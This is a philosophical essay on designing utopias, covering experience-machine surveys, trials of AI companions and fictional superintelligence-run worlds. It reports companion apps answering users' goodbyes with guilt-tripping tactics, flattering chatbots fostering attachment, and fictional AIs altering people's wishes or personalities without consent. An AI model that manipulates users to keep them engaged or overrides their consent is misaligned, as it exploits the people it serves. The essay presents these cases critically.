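The usual example of losing contact with reality is a machine that the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences at a time, and while inside you would not know they were simulated. Other people could plug in too, so you would not need to stay outside to look after them.

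Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is hardly brave or kind. And the machine would limit us to a world that people had made. Philosophers have often used the thought experiment against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure makes a life go well, because refusing would be a mistake if pleasure were all that mattered.

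The machine is a poor test of whether people value reality alone, because it removes all three things at once. A mother might refuse because she wants to be with her actual children, but she might be willing to move to a simulation if they came along. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other factors that critics suspect influence people's answers, including doubts about whether the machine would work, reluctance to give up responsibility for loved ones, and horror at Nozick's description of it.

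Critics have paid most attention to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested for it by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that a stranger tells them their whole life has come from an experience machine, which they entered by mistake. They can return to reality or stay, and if they stay they will forget the conversation. De Brigard varied what the students were told about their real lives.

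| Real life outside the machine | Students who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No description | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result mainly shows that people dislike prison. In the other two cases, about half chose the life they knew. If contact with reality were all that mattered to them, nearly everyone should have left, and if pleasure were all that mattered, the prospect of Monaco should have tempted most of them to leave. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also includes aversion to risk in its argument, since an unknown life could turn out badly, even in Monaco.

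Staying plugged in may be rational. *Experience machine experiments* describes the philosopher Basil Smith's alternative explanation, that people want to keep their existing relationships. A student who unplugged would leave behind everyone she had ever loved. In De Brigard's story, a computer program generates those people, so if she stays for them, she is choosing a familiar mother who may have no mind over real strangers. She may not have fully accepted that her mother is artificial, or she may think twenty years of memories matter anyway.

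Dan Weijers (2014) tried to measure the influences separately by changing Nozick's story in steps. In a version close to the original, about 16% of participants would connect to the machine. The figure rose by 16 percentage points when he added details to rule out irrelevant worries, and by another 12 when people chose for a stranger instead of themselves. In the last version, the stranger had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so neither option was the status quo. This change added 12 more points, which produced a narrow majority for the machine.

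On these figures, the final change to the status quo accounts for 12 of the 40 points. That share might have been different if Weijers had made the changes in another order, and choosing for a stranger may already weaken people's preference for what is familiar. Choosing for a stranger also introduces a new problem, because people may recommend a safe and pleasant life that they would find empty themselves, as a friend might advise you against a risky career that she would choose for herself.

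Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that about 29% of people would enter the machine's tank, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Someone who takes a pill can still go to work and have dinner with her family, so she keeps other people's company and the world she shares with them. The higher figure suggests that some people refuse the tank because they would lose these things, or because they dislike tanks, rather than because they insist that every feeling must match the facts.

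Status quo bias seems real. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four scenarios from the original 1988 research in two experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, and found good support for the bias in three of the scenarios. The scenarios involved decisions such as how to invest money, so the replication can't show how much the bias affects a choice between worlds.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses an expertise objection, which holds that surveys of ordinary people are a poor way to challenge philosophers' conclusions. In a large 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. Philosophers are probably less likely than other people to misunderstand the question, but they are just as attached to their families and routines, so their training offers little protection against a bias toward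 the life they already have.

Even in Weijers's last version, over 40% of people chose reality for a stranger who had no ties to it. A designer who applied the average answer to everyone would put many people in the wrong world.

### Studies of AI companions

People who talk to AI companions today stay in the ordinary world, so studies of them can't show what a private world would be like. The studies do provide some evidence about replacing other minds with AI, if present chatbots aren't conscious, as most researchers assume. Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion. About a third of those users found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to real friends.

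AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) asked people to spend fifteen minutes on different activities. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, people used a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after the sessions. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. Participants also underestimated how much the AI would help, which is a reason not to rely on people's predictions about such companions.

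A fifteen-minute conversation with a stranger sets a low standard for human company, though, because the stranger doesn't know you and won't be there next week. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human company over two weeks. About 300 first-year university students either messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged another student chosen at random, or wrote a short daily journal entry. Loneliness fell reliably among those who messaged a fellow student, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. Even a randomly chosen student may have helped more because a fellow student can become someone to have lunch with.

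Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a larger trial. They assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some participants typed, while others talked to a neutral or more expressive voice. Their conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. These differences had only small and mixed effects. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

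As Ruan and colleagues point out, every group in this trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks without one would have been better. The researchers also didn't control how much each person used it. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also use chatbots more because they have more empty evenings.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) controlled the companion's behaviour more directly, adjusting how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its user in trials with 3,532 people. People liked the more relationship-seeking versions at first. Over a month, they enjoyed them less but showed more signs of attachment and more interest in future AI companionship. This resembles the effect Berridge attributes to some brain electrodes, which seem to make a person want something more than they enjoy it. The month of use brought no detectable benefit to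 people's psychological health.

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattering chatbots drew people back but left them less satisfied with face-to-face company. This suggests one way companions might change what people expect from each other. A friend who interrupts, forgets or disagrees may seem worse after three weeks with a chatbot that never does. But Ruan and colleagues note that the trial mainly compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. It is therefore evidence against flattery, and the neutral chatbot may have been harmless.

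Companies have a reason to prefer the flattering version. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that he would miss something. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to fourteen times as many messages as they did after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Celestia wouldn't need such tactics with people who were happy in their shards, but it would have a strong reason to use them on anyone still thinking of leaving.

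Some of these companions' shortcomings come from the limits of current technology. Ruan and colleagues describe a woman whose ChatGPT boyfriend lost his memory of her about once a week, after roughly 30,000 words, and who grieved each time as if they had broken up. A better system would remember her. What they call reciprocity would be harder to supply. Two people can tell each other their fears, and one can pick the other up from the airport despite hating to drive. A chatbot without fears can't confide any, and it gives up nothing by talking to someone late at night.

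Ruan and colleagues cite research linking willingness to make sacrifices with well-being in couples. Being happy probably also makes couples more willing to sacrifice, so the link doesn't prove that sacrifice makes people happy. Still, many people want a partner who would drive them to the airport even when it's inconvenient, and a machine can't make that sacrifice if every errand is equally easy for it.

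### What defenders can say

For some people, the alternative to an artificial companion is no companion. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. The respondents were lonelier than typical students, and 30 said the app had ended their suicidal thoughts. The survey can't establish how many lives the app saved, because the students had chosen to use it and there was no comparison group. But it would be cruel to tell a 90-year-old widower who has outlived his friends to talk to no one rather than to a machine. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether a lover without consciousness was worse than involuntary celibacy. Another thought that only someone with good prospects could consider the two almost equally bad.

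This argument supports offering companions to lonely people, though perhaps not making them as attractive as possible. A companion could encourage its user to ring his daughter or join a choir, and count it as a success when he had less time to talk to it. Some philosophers have similarly proposed that present chatbots act more like friends by disagreeing with users or declining to be servile.

Defenders can also argue from freedom that an adult who prefers a private world harms nobody by entering it, and Yudkowsky admits that he can't prove such a person wrong. The claim that she harms nobody isn't quite true, because each departure leaves less company for those who remain, as the two friends who meet once in twenty-seven years show. But people have never had a right to everyone else's company. A woman who moves abroad or enters a convent also leaves her friends behind, and few people would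 stop her.

A designer could respect her choice and still let her reverse it easily. She could keep an address where old friends could reach her, know which of her companions were conscious, and come out every few years to see what she was missing before deciding again. Celestia gives people much less freedom, since one drunken sentence is enough to commit them and nothing outside remains to return to.

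Defenders may also argue that artificial companions could be conscious. On one philosophical account, friendship needs only mostly rewarding interactions and good intentions on both sides, and some philosophers conclude that people can already be friends with an AI. It is doubtful whether today's chatbots have intentions in the relevant sense, but there would be no such doubt about a future companion with a mind of its own. A private world full of these companions would at least not be lonely.

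Troy Jollimore discusses an artificial companion in *This Endless Space*, an essay about Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. Jollimore accepts that a relationship with a program might be pleasant and satisfying, but worries that it could still lack what we most want from love. In the film, Theodore learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. She later leaves him and all the others because she has outgrown human company.

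His heartbreak is some evidence in her favour. A companion who can leave has wishes that don't depend on her owner, which is much of what people hope for when they want to be loved. But no manufacturer could sell Samantha as a perfect partner, because it couldn't guarantee both that she will stay and that she is free to leave.

### Making a person to please another

A designer could get around this by creating conscious companions who never want to leave. Celestia does this for David with Butterscotch, who begins as a game character he befriends after another pony bullies her. After he uploads, Celestia gives Butterscotch a mind of her own and removes most of the bullying from her past. Butterscotch is happy and loves David.

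It isn't obvious who has a complaint. Butterscotch had no earlier wishes for Celestia to override, and the contented beings that Trurl built had none either. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) defends creating robots that enjoy serving people. He argues that letting a robot do laundry is no injustice if it loves doing laundry, and that the robot would have no reason to wish its makers had given it other tastes. Human parents also pass on tastes that their children never chose.

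Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) disagree, arguing that anyone who creates an AI with human moral standing should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. A being made to consider its interests less important than its owner's might cheerfully sacrifice itself for his convenience, but its cheerfulness would not make the sacrifice acceptable. Parents who raised a daughter to want only the happiness of the boy next door would have wronged her, even if he turned out to be kind.

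The daughter at least has a temperament that her parents didn't design, and she will meet other people who might change her mind. Butterscotch may never have either advantage. She is also very vulnerable to changes in David. He could tire of her after a century, ask Celestia to make him forget her, or choose to die, which Celestia sometimes permits. A wife can build a life without her husband because she values other things, but all of Butterscotch's values concern David.

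A designer could give Butterscotch friends and ambitions that have nothing to do with David, and the ability to fall out of love with him. She might suit him slightly less well. He would have to notice what she wanted and spend some evenings without her.

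## Designs that try to meet all the requirements together

Giving Butterscotch a life of her own would make her a slightly worse match for David. Similar conflicts arise among the requirements for a whole world, and *31 Laws of Fun* leaves readers to work out how to satisfy them all at once.

Safety conflicts with having something at stake. The laws require events to have lasting consequences, but they also require that mistakes not ruin anyone. Suppose a designer takes at most a year to replace anything people lose. Nobody grieves for long, but a man who has guarded his grandmother's letters for a century has achieved very little, because the designer would have replaced them if he had lost them. Freedom conflicts with protection from temptation, since preventing a woman from wrecking her mind in one bad evening leaves her with fewer options.

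Tailoring a world to each person also conflicts with sharing it, since Nora and Tom could each have ideal evenings only by living apart. Growth conflicts with equality too. A reader of *everything is okay*, another description of a future utopia, imagined a world where everyone gets a perfect challenge each day and moves to a harder course when they do well. Friends who learned at different speeds would soon be in different classes, like the two sisters whose abilities grew at different rates.

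A designer can often find a compromise, such as a waiting period before a dangerous choice. But people would want different compromises, so several writers have imagined worlds that let the inhabitants choose their own.

### Choosing how much danger to face

In "Just Another Day in Utopia", Stuart Armstrong, then an AI researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lets each character choose a level of danger and pain. Ishtar wakes up locked in a safe on a plane that is about to crash. She gets out, cuts off one of the plane's wings and rides it down into an oak tree. The Machines that run this world would not have let the fall kill her, but it hurts because she has chosen to feel moderate pain. Her kidnapped lover, Ted, has chosen never to feel more than brief discomfort. When robot gangsters shoot at Ishtar in the street, the bullets just miss the passers-by, who have all asked for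 slight excitement that week and throw themselves to the ground enthusiastically.

Ishtar's day is full of challenge, novelty and company. To give it real consequences, she has risked a Stradivarius violin, which Nero may permanently destroy. One reader objected that all of humanity would lose the violin for one woman's thrill, and suggested that Ishtar alone should be unable to hear it again. This is a good solution because the loss would still be real but would fall only on the person who chose the risk. Permanent losses also add up in a world where nobody dies. About 650 of Stradivari's instruments survive, so if adventurers destroyed one a year, none would be left after about 650 years.

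People can have something at stake without being in danger. A reader of *The challenge of writing Utopia* pointed out that most sitcoms more or less take place in utopia, since nobody is likely to die and the problems come from other people. *31 Laws of Fun* similarly tells authors that life won't become boringly easy as long as their characters can make things difficult for each other.

Ishtar gives up some control over her own story. The oak belongs to a painter who has spent two centuries shaping a garden without help or protection from the Machines. He remarks that their meeting feels planned, and she agrees. She leaves her grandfather's diary with him, confident that the Machines will one day lead her children there. She knows the Machines arrange such events and has asked them to, so the arrangement is more like a game than secret rule. The painter has asked only that the Machines leave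 him alone, yet they seem to have used his garden as a setting for her adventure.

### Living several lives at once

In *The Adventure* (Armstrong, 2020), people avoid many choices by living several lives at once. Superintelligences called the Powers run the civilisation, and most people run three or four main copies of themselves and up to a dozen minor ones. One copy of a person may be a celibate priest in a strict medieval community while another is a prostitute in a palace of pleasure. Grant, an old man who had his body frozen at death, wakes up young in a simulated museum. His granddaughter has arranged for him to chase escaped goblins before he has time to panic. One copy of him spends ten years studying the sandworms he must get past to enter a city, while another cooks dinner for his granddaughter.

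The granddaughter explains that the priest can be sincere in his self-denial because he isn't really missing anything. Living several lives through copies lets strict communities survive without trapping anyone, but it also removes much of what a vow means. A woman who wants her husband to have chosen her over other lives would not get that from a man who is living six. If one copy spends years in an unhappy community, those years are no less unhappy because another copy is having a good time elsewhere.

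Armstrong's ingenious answer to the conflict between growth and equality is to keep the gaps between people small, as many cultures in the story do. One character reasons that people mainly object to large inequalities, and that those who are ahead need only a slight lead to enjoy it. This would work well for a running race, which is as satisfying to win by a metre as by a lap, but it works less well for intelligence. Grant's granddaughter, for example, can predict most of what he will do.

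She also gives Grant complete control of his own mind when he insists on it. He starts with a small, sensible increase in his caution. This makes him notice more dangers, so he raises his caution again. She returns to find him hiding in a fortress hundreds of kilometres long, which attacks her with lasers and a nuclear explosion. She restores his personality without asking, and argues that his past self would have wanted it, that about 98% of the civilisation's subcultures would approve, and that he will agree afterwards, which he does.

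His agreement means something because he gives it with his original mind, whereas Celestia had just altered Lars's wishes. But his granddaughter gave him the controls even though she expected that he might become paranoid, so his freedom was partly a lesson she had planned. The story also leaves out the harder case, in which the altered Grant is calm and happy and wants to stay as he is.

The people of *The Adventure* can ignore the Powers' requests, but they can't put themselves permanently beyond the Powers' reach. One newly created mind considers allowing this but decides against it, because nobody could then step in if an independent group went bad. People also lose their rights as humans if they change themselves too much.

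### Renewing people or joining them together

The superintelligence in "The Maker of MIND", a story by Tomás B., sets a similar limit but offers a remedy for weariness. The narrator spent ten years playing an evil wizard in a fantasy simulation and now surfs during the week and drinks beer with a historian on Sundays. People who are tired of life can ask MIND for a "rebirth", which temporarily makes them learn faster and forget more. MIND recommends one every one to three centuries. Rebirth keeps a very long life fresh, but MIND won't let people become more than its idea of human, and nothing they do affects history any more.

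Eitan Nowak, who led the team behind MIND, considers this an endless childhood. He has refused rebirth for more than a thousand years. He now hallucinates, forgets conversations within days, and has had the same argument with the historian hundreds of times. MIND won't change him without his consent, but it won't let him die either. He finally gives in and turns up smiling to ask for a part as a mad scientist.

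MIND kept its rule about consent, but it left Nowak only endless madness as an alternative to rebirth, so his agreement is weak evidence that he wanted to be reborn. If MIND had also offered him death, or the chance to grow into something more than human, his choice would have shown more about what he wanted. Several readers would still gladly choose this world over the present one.

Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* describes people who do go beyond such limits. A lonely programmer discovers a profound connection through an interface in his brain. AI codes better than he does, so he spends most of his working day talking to users about the problems they want to solve. By the end, there is a hive mind. Joining minds is one way to meet the needs for both growth and company, since people who grow as one can't leave each other behind. But they would give up much of their separateness, and people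 who share every thought can't surprise each other. In *Book Announcement The Gentle Romance*, Ngo says the struggle to hold on to one's identity is the theme that connects the stories in his collection of the same name.

One reader asked how the programmer keeps his job when the AIs in the story understand people so well. A designer who wanted to copy this future would need to know what stopped the AIs from taking over everything else.

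### Asking everyone first

The epilogue of Alexander Wales's novel *Worth the Candle* (adapted by a reader to stand alone) makes consent the main rule. A being called the Authority gains unlimited power and sends a representative to each person. One representative tells a farmer pulling up weeds that his crop is worthless and that he never has to work again. The Authority asks before it changes a body or reads a mind, except that it heals sick children at once because it considers their consent obvious. Before it brings a dead boy back to his mother, it consults his father and his friends.

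People then choose among many heavens. In the lowest, they do all the work themselves and can be hurt or die. In the highest, they become far more intelligent. One woman spends her first afternoon sunbathing outside her new beach house with an artificial best friend. This choice of heavens meets the needs for freedom and a life that suits each person better than most designs do. People who prefer the old world may stay on Old Earth, where the Authority replaces everyone who leaves with an actor who feels nothing and will admit to being an actor if asked.

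Mercen, a university teacher, learns that about 40% of his class would already be actors if he stayed, and that 80% of his students will probably have left by the end of the conversation. He can keep his job and classroom, but not the students who made him want to stay. Consent protects each student's choice to leave, but it doesn't help Mercen, whose life depended on their company.

Nobody can consent to being born, so the Authority decides who may have children on Old Earth. It also moved Mercen's students out of the room before asking them. He observes that great power puts pressure on people even when its owner doesn't use it. A reader also complained that people who can withdraw from danger at any time have not really risked anything. People in the lowest heavens can escape further pain by leaving, which raises the same problem as rescuing the climber on Everest.

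One person's utopia is another's dystopia when people's wishes involve each other, as Mercen's do. The Authority comes to believe this is always true, but that seems too strong, since a gardener and a chess player could both be happy in the same town.

### Communities that people can join and leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which also contains the experience machine, Nozick based a political theory on the variety of people's wishes. He listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and doubted that any one kind of society would be best for all of them.

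Nozick asked readers to imagine that anyone can create a world with any inhabitants they like, but that each inhabitant can also leave and create another. If you make yourself emperor, your subjects will leave for a world without you. Nozick called a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that others would stay in with them. Communities would then compete for members. Suppose Lena would make the members of a theatre company 12 points better off in total by joining, and the members of a fishing village 15 points better off. The village can offer her more than the company can, but neither will give her more than she adds.

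Real people can't create worlds at will, so Nozick proposed the nearest practical arrangement. People would form communities, try them out, and leave those they disliked. No community could force its way of life on outsiders, but it could be as strict as it liked with members who had chosen to join. Nozick thought this would work better than designing one society in advance, because nobody knows enough to get the design right, and unattractive communities would lose their members.

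The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar idea through a role-playing game. In the version he describes in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Alexander, 2014), people who disagree about how to live settle on different islands. A central government, UniGov, collects taxes, stops islands from harming each other, and makes sure that people can leave. Alexander saw the idea as the culmination of liberal principles, but notes that Nozick had presented it as the culmination of libertarian principles and the writer Mencius Moldbug as the culmination of conservative ones.

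People with such different politics like the idea, which is a strength, but they may like it for incompatible reasons. A conservative may like that an island can keep its traditions, while a liberal may like that a teenager can escape them.

### Who is able to leave

Competition for members does not help someone whom every community would find a burden. Suppose a disabled man adds 3 points of benefit to a community, but caring for him takes 8 from the other members, so no community gains by admitting him. A superintelligence could remove most of this problem by providing the care itself. He could then join any community that would have him, but the superintelligence could not make the people there want his friendship without changing them.

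People may also be unable to leave because they would lose too much. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against several Hutterites whose farming colony in Manitoba had expelled them for joining another church. They wanted a share of the colony's property, but they had agreed when they became members that everything belonged to the Hutterite church. A designer could give everyone who leaves a house and an income, but could not replace family members who refuse to speak to them.

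Children make the problem harder, because they haven't chosen their community. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected in part because only one of the three teenagers involved had told the trial court what she wanted. Most Amish children later join the church, but we can't infer from this how many would have joined if they'd had more schooling or a job waiting elsewhere. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that girls in strict communities often have the most reason to leave and the least ability to do so, since they may have little education and marry young.

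Nozick recognised that children need to know about other ways of life, and that some communities would want to prevent this. A central government could send teachers to every island, but then communities that want to raise children without this knowledge couldn't do so. The framework therefore can't be neutral between ways of life, and it favours those that can survive when children know about the alternatives. This is probably the right choice, but the designer makes it for everyone.

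Even an adult who knows the alternatives and has money may stay because her community has shaped what she wants. This adaptive preference doesn't show that the community has wronged her, since every upbringing shapes what people want. If she were willing to go, spending a year elsewhere with a guaranteed place to return to would help her find out whether she stays out of conviction or because other ways of life are unfamiliar.

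### The rules that everyone shares

Someone has to stop communities from conquering each other and to protect people who want to leave their community. If a superintelligence does this, the result can look much like Tegmark's benevolent dictator. The superintelligence can have a narrower job than the dictator, as Tegmark's gatekeeper does, but people would still have to trust it to keep to that job.

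Communities also can't settle every question for themselves. Someone has to decide who counts as a person, how old a child must be to leave, and what makes consent valid. One reader of the *Worth the Candle* adaptation added that resources also have to be divided. If millions of people each ask for millions of galaxies, the Authority has to ration them, and moving to another heaven won't create more galaxies.

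A plural design makes the designer's task smaller. Suppose a designer faces 100 questions about how people should live and has a 95% chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is about 0.6%. If communities can settle 95 of the questions for themselves, the designer has to answer only five, and the chance of getting all five right is about 77%. But the shared questions are probably the hardest. If the chance of answering each one correctly is only 80%, the chance of getting all five right falls to about 33%.

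These invented numbers illustrate why a plural design is worth having and why it doesn't solve the whole problem. It leaves most of life to people who can change their minds, but the designer still has to choose the common rules. People can't escape a mistake in those rules by moving, as they might if the mistake were in one community's rules, so they would need a way to change them. The Authority in Wales's story offers very little of this. It tells Mercen that it will listen to complaints and perhaps change its mind.

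## Telling a misjudged utopia from a good future that feels alien

People who all live under the same rules can correct a bad rule only if they can tell that it is bad and not just unfamiliar. Their first reaction is a poor guide. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Franklin was probably clever and forward-looking enough to agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks our world would still amaze, disgust and frighten him, and that some of what upset him would be improvements. Moral tastes change more than people remember. A film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and crowds in the sixteenth century enjoyed watching a cat burn.

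Yudkowsky expects a really good future to shock us in the same way, because it would be better than our world, not because it hid some dark flaw. So a visitor can't tell from his horror whether he is in a misjudged utopia or a good future. Stephen Grass was horrified on his first night on Mars, and Franklin might be just as horrified by his first evening in modern Philadelphia.

### Worlds that offend their author

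Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. In *Building Weirdtopia*, also from January 2009, he turned this into an exercise in imagining a weirdtopia, a world that is arguably better than ours and offends our present ideals. He had noticed that utopias and dystopias both confirm what their authors already believe. A libertarian, for example, can enjoy describing either a free society or a nightmare of regulation.

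His example is about public understanding of science. In his utopia, everyone over the age of nine understands Newton's physics, and in his dystopia, people consider science boring or even treasonous. In his weirdtopia, people keep science secret so that nobody spoils the surprises, and they join small groups with frightening initiation rituals. Each person may know only basic science but has made revolutionary discoveries in it.

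His readers supplied others. In one, being rich is shameful because a decent person lives by her wits and owns little. In another, the country picks a president by lot each year and never tells her. Officials follow her around, write down anything that sounds like a decree, and put it into effect after her term ends.

Yudkowsky warned that shocking people doesn't make anyone right. He thought that most possible changes would make the world worse, and that only a few would upset us while making it better. He also found his invented world so attractive that he struggled to resist it, and he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks was a good idea after all. He may have learned something or just grown fond of his own invention. Unless disease has already been eliminated, keeping science secret would cause patients to die because doctors couldn't compare notes.

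### Whether Franklin would be wrong

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that the world has improved since Franklin's time. The reader suggested that Franklin might be horrified by the present because some of it is horrifying and he reasoned about morality better than we do. Another reader answered that people's deepest values have changed little since the Enlightenment, so Franklin would object either to things that really are bad, such as nuclear bombs, or to things that were only taboo, such as gay marriage. A third replied that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values.

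The third reader is right that we can't dismiss a belief just by calling it a taboo. Franklin owned slaves for decades but ended his life as president of an abolition society, so his views on slavery moved towards ours within his lifetime. He also gave up meat for a while in his youth, and he might be appalled by factory farms, as many people are now. If he recoiled from both a woman senator and a factory farm, most of us would say he was wrong about the first, but he could be right about the second.

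### Why descriptions of utopia repel people

Readers of a utopia are in Franklin's position, except that they have only a description to judge from. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that described utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from facing difficulties together. They sound alien because people are used to improving life one step at a time, and a world many steps away lacks countless things they value but couldn't list.

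Karnofsky argues in *Visualizing Utopia* that many utopias feel totalitarian because they are homogeneous. An author can describe only a few ways of life in detail, so readers imagine everyone living in those ways.

He had this reaction to *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and the like. Each sentence of the summary he quotes sounded like an improvement for most people, yet he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. When he surveyed several hundred people about various utopias, none averaged 4 or higher on a five-point scale. The most popular stressed freedom and let people choose their own activities, while the one he had built around government did very badly. These results surprised him because most of the respondents were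 on the political left.

A vague promise of freedom lets readers imagine keeping whatever they like about their present lives, but it is hard to picture. Details make it vivid but bring back the three complaints. One way to check a complaint is to add more detail. Describing ten more villages should help if a world seems uniform only because the author described one, but not if everyone really must raise children communally and never say thank you, as in *Walden Two*.

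Joe Carlsmith thinks a profoundly better future is physically possible, and that our failure to picture one is little evidence against this. He worries that detailed utopias are too small, and cites Bostrom's joke about apes who consider whether to evolve into humans and list unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would be right about the bananas but would miss nearly every other advantage of being human. Very abstract utopias, such as eternal union with perfect love, give readers nothing specific to want.

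Carlsmith prefers to start from the best moments of people's lives, when they are surprised at how good life can be, and to imagine going much further in the same direction. Human brains are capable of such moments, but that doesn't prove anyone could live like that most of the time. Orwell would ask whether such moments would feel as good without ordinary days for comparison. Carlsmith acknowledges that our values may be too limited for anything much better to matter to us.

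Designers can also use his argument in a way he would not welcome. If the best future is beyond our understanding, they can answer any complaint by saying that we will appreciate the change later, so people need ways to check that claim.

### Five tests

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When someone objects to increasing or reducing some quantity, we ask her whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is about right. If she can't, she may simply prefer what she is used to. Suppose Franklin recoiled from the idea of women voting. In 1787 he had argued against limiting the vote to landowners, so he didn't want a smaller electorate either, and he would have to explain why the electorate of his own time was about the right size.

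Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the current level. A body temperature of 37°C is better than 32 or 42 because our organs evolved to work at it. The test also works only for things that can go up or down, so it can't be used to judge Stephen Grass's objection to losing one particular woman.

One can also ask the residents whether they approve, provided that nobody has altered their values. Ana's enthusiasm for sorting beads doesn't count, because it came after the designer rewired her. But the residents' answer may depend on when they are asked. Most people wanted the genie dead on the first day, but they might have voted the other way a month later, even though it never altered anyone's mind. The approval of people born into a world is even harder to judge, because they have no earlier values to compare with their present ones.

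Approval is worth more if people reached it by learning something than if someone manipulated them into it. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers telling the two apart by asking whether the same method could have convinced people of anything. If a pattern of flashing pixels can make you believe whatever its maker likes, the fact that you believe something after seeing it is no evidence that it's true. But most people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and we don't call that manipulation.

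The criterion also misses some cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. It passes the criterion because its content is what changes readers. An altruist may consider the novel brainwashing before she reads it but will consider it insight afterward.

The power to leave or to undo a change limits the damage if the other tests give the wrong answer. Yet some excellent changes are permanent, such as the eradication of smallpox. A change may also remove people's wish to go back, so they never use their right to do so. And returning may be pointless if everyone else has gone, as Mercen found when his students left for their heavens.

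*31 Laws of Fun* holds that people should make their own destinies, so it matters whether the inhabitants brought the change about themselves, but this is a poor measure of whether the change was good. People built factory farms themselves, while the Union army ended slavery in states whose voters wanted to keep it. The enslaved people in those states had no vote, so the test also has to account for which inhabitants made the decision.

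The table applies these tests to Franklin's visit and to three fictional worlds.

| Test | Franklin in our time | Stephen Grass's Mars | The Super Happy People's offer | The Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Franklin must explain any objection to both more voters and fewer | Little use, since Stephen wants a particular person back | Humans must explain why they want neither less pain nor more | Critics must explain why they want rulers no cleverer than ours, and can say that nobody could overrule a Mind |
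| Approval with unaltered values | Probably from most people, but they grew up here | No at first, perhaps yes later | Impossible afterwards, since everyone would be altered | Apparently from most people, but they grew up there |
| Learning, not manipulation | Partly, along with propaganda and advertising | Unclear, since the genie doesn't lie but has designed companions to win people over | No, the operation changes people's feelings directly | Hard to tell, since a Mind could probably persuade people of almost anything |
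| Power to leave or undo | Yes for most laws, no for the invention of nuclear weapons | No, the genie has gone and the women are decades away | No | Yes, but people who leave lose its technology |
| Brought about by the inhabitants | By humanity, though many people had no say | No, by one programmer and his machine | No, by aliens | By their ancestors and their machines, though the Minds now do most of the work |

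Mars and the aliens' offer do badly, while the Culture does about as well as our own time. Its people may have no less say than most of us, which weakens the case that the Minds have spoiled the Culture. But the comparison assumes that the Minds are honest, as Banks says they are.

The aliens' offer gets a mixed result, which seems right. Humans have good reason to refuse an irreversible operation that someone else imposes. But they have no good answer to why children should feel exactly as much pain as they do now. Pain warns of injury, but a burn keeps hurting long after a child has taken her hand away.

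Several tests together can separate good worlds from bad ones much better than one test can. Suppose that 1,000 possible worlds would shock us and only 10 of them are better than ours, and that each test passes 90% of the good worlds and 10% of the bad ones. After one test, 9 good worlds and 99 bad ones remain, so a world that passes has one chance in twelve of being good. After three independent tests, about 7 good worlds and 1 bad one remain.

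The tests aren't independent if the designer is a skilled manipulator. It could win people's approval, remove their wish to leave, and persuade them to make the change themselves, so passing all three tests would be only slightly stronger evidence than passing one. Evidence about how people came to approve is therefore the most important to collect, but also the hardest to get from inside the society.

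### What people would want if they knew more

All five tests rely on what people think now or will think after the change. Coherent extrapolated volition, the goal Yudkowsky proposed for an AI in 2004, relies instead on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would work out these wishes and act only where they agreed.

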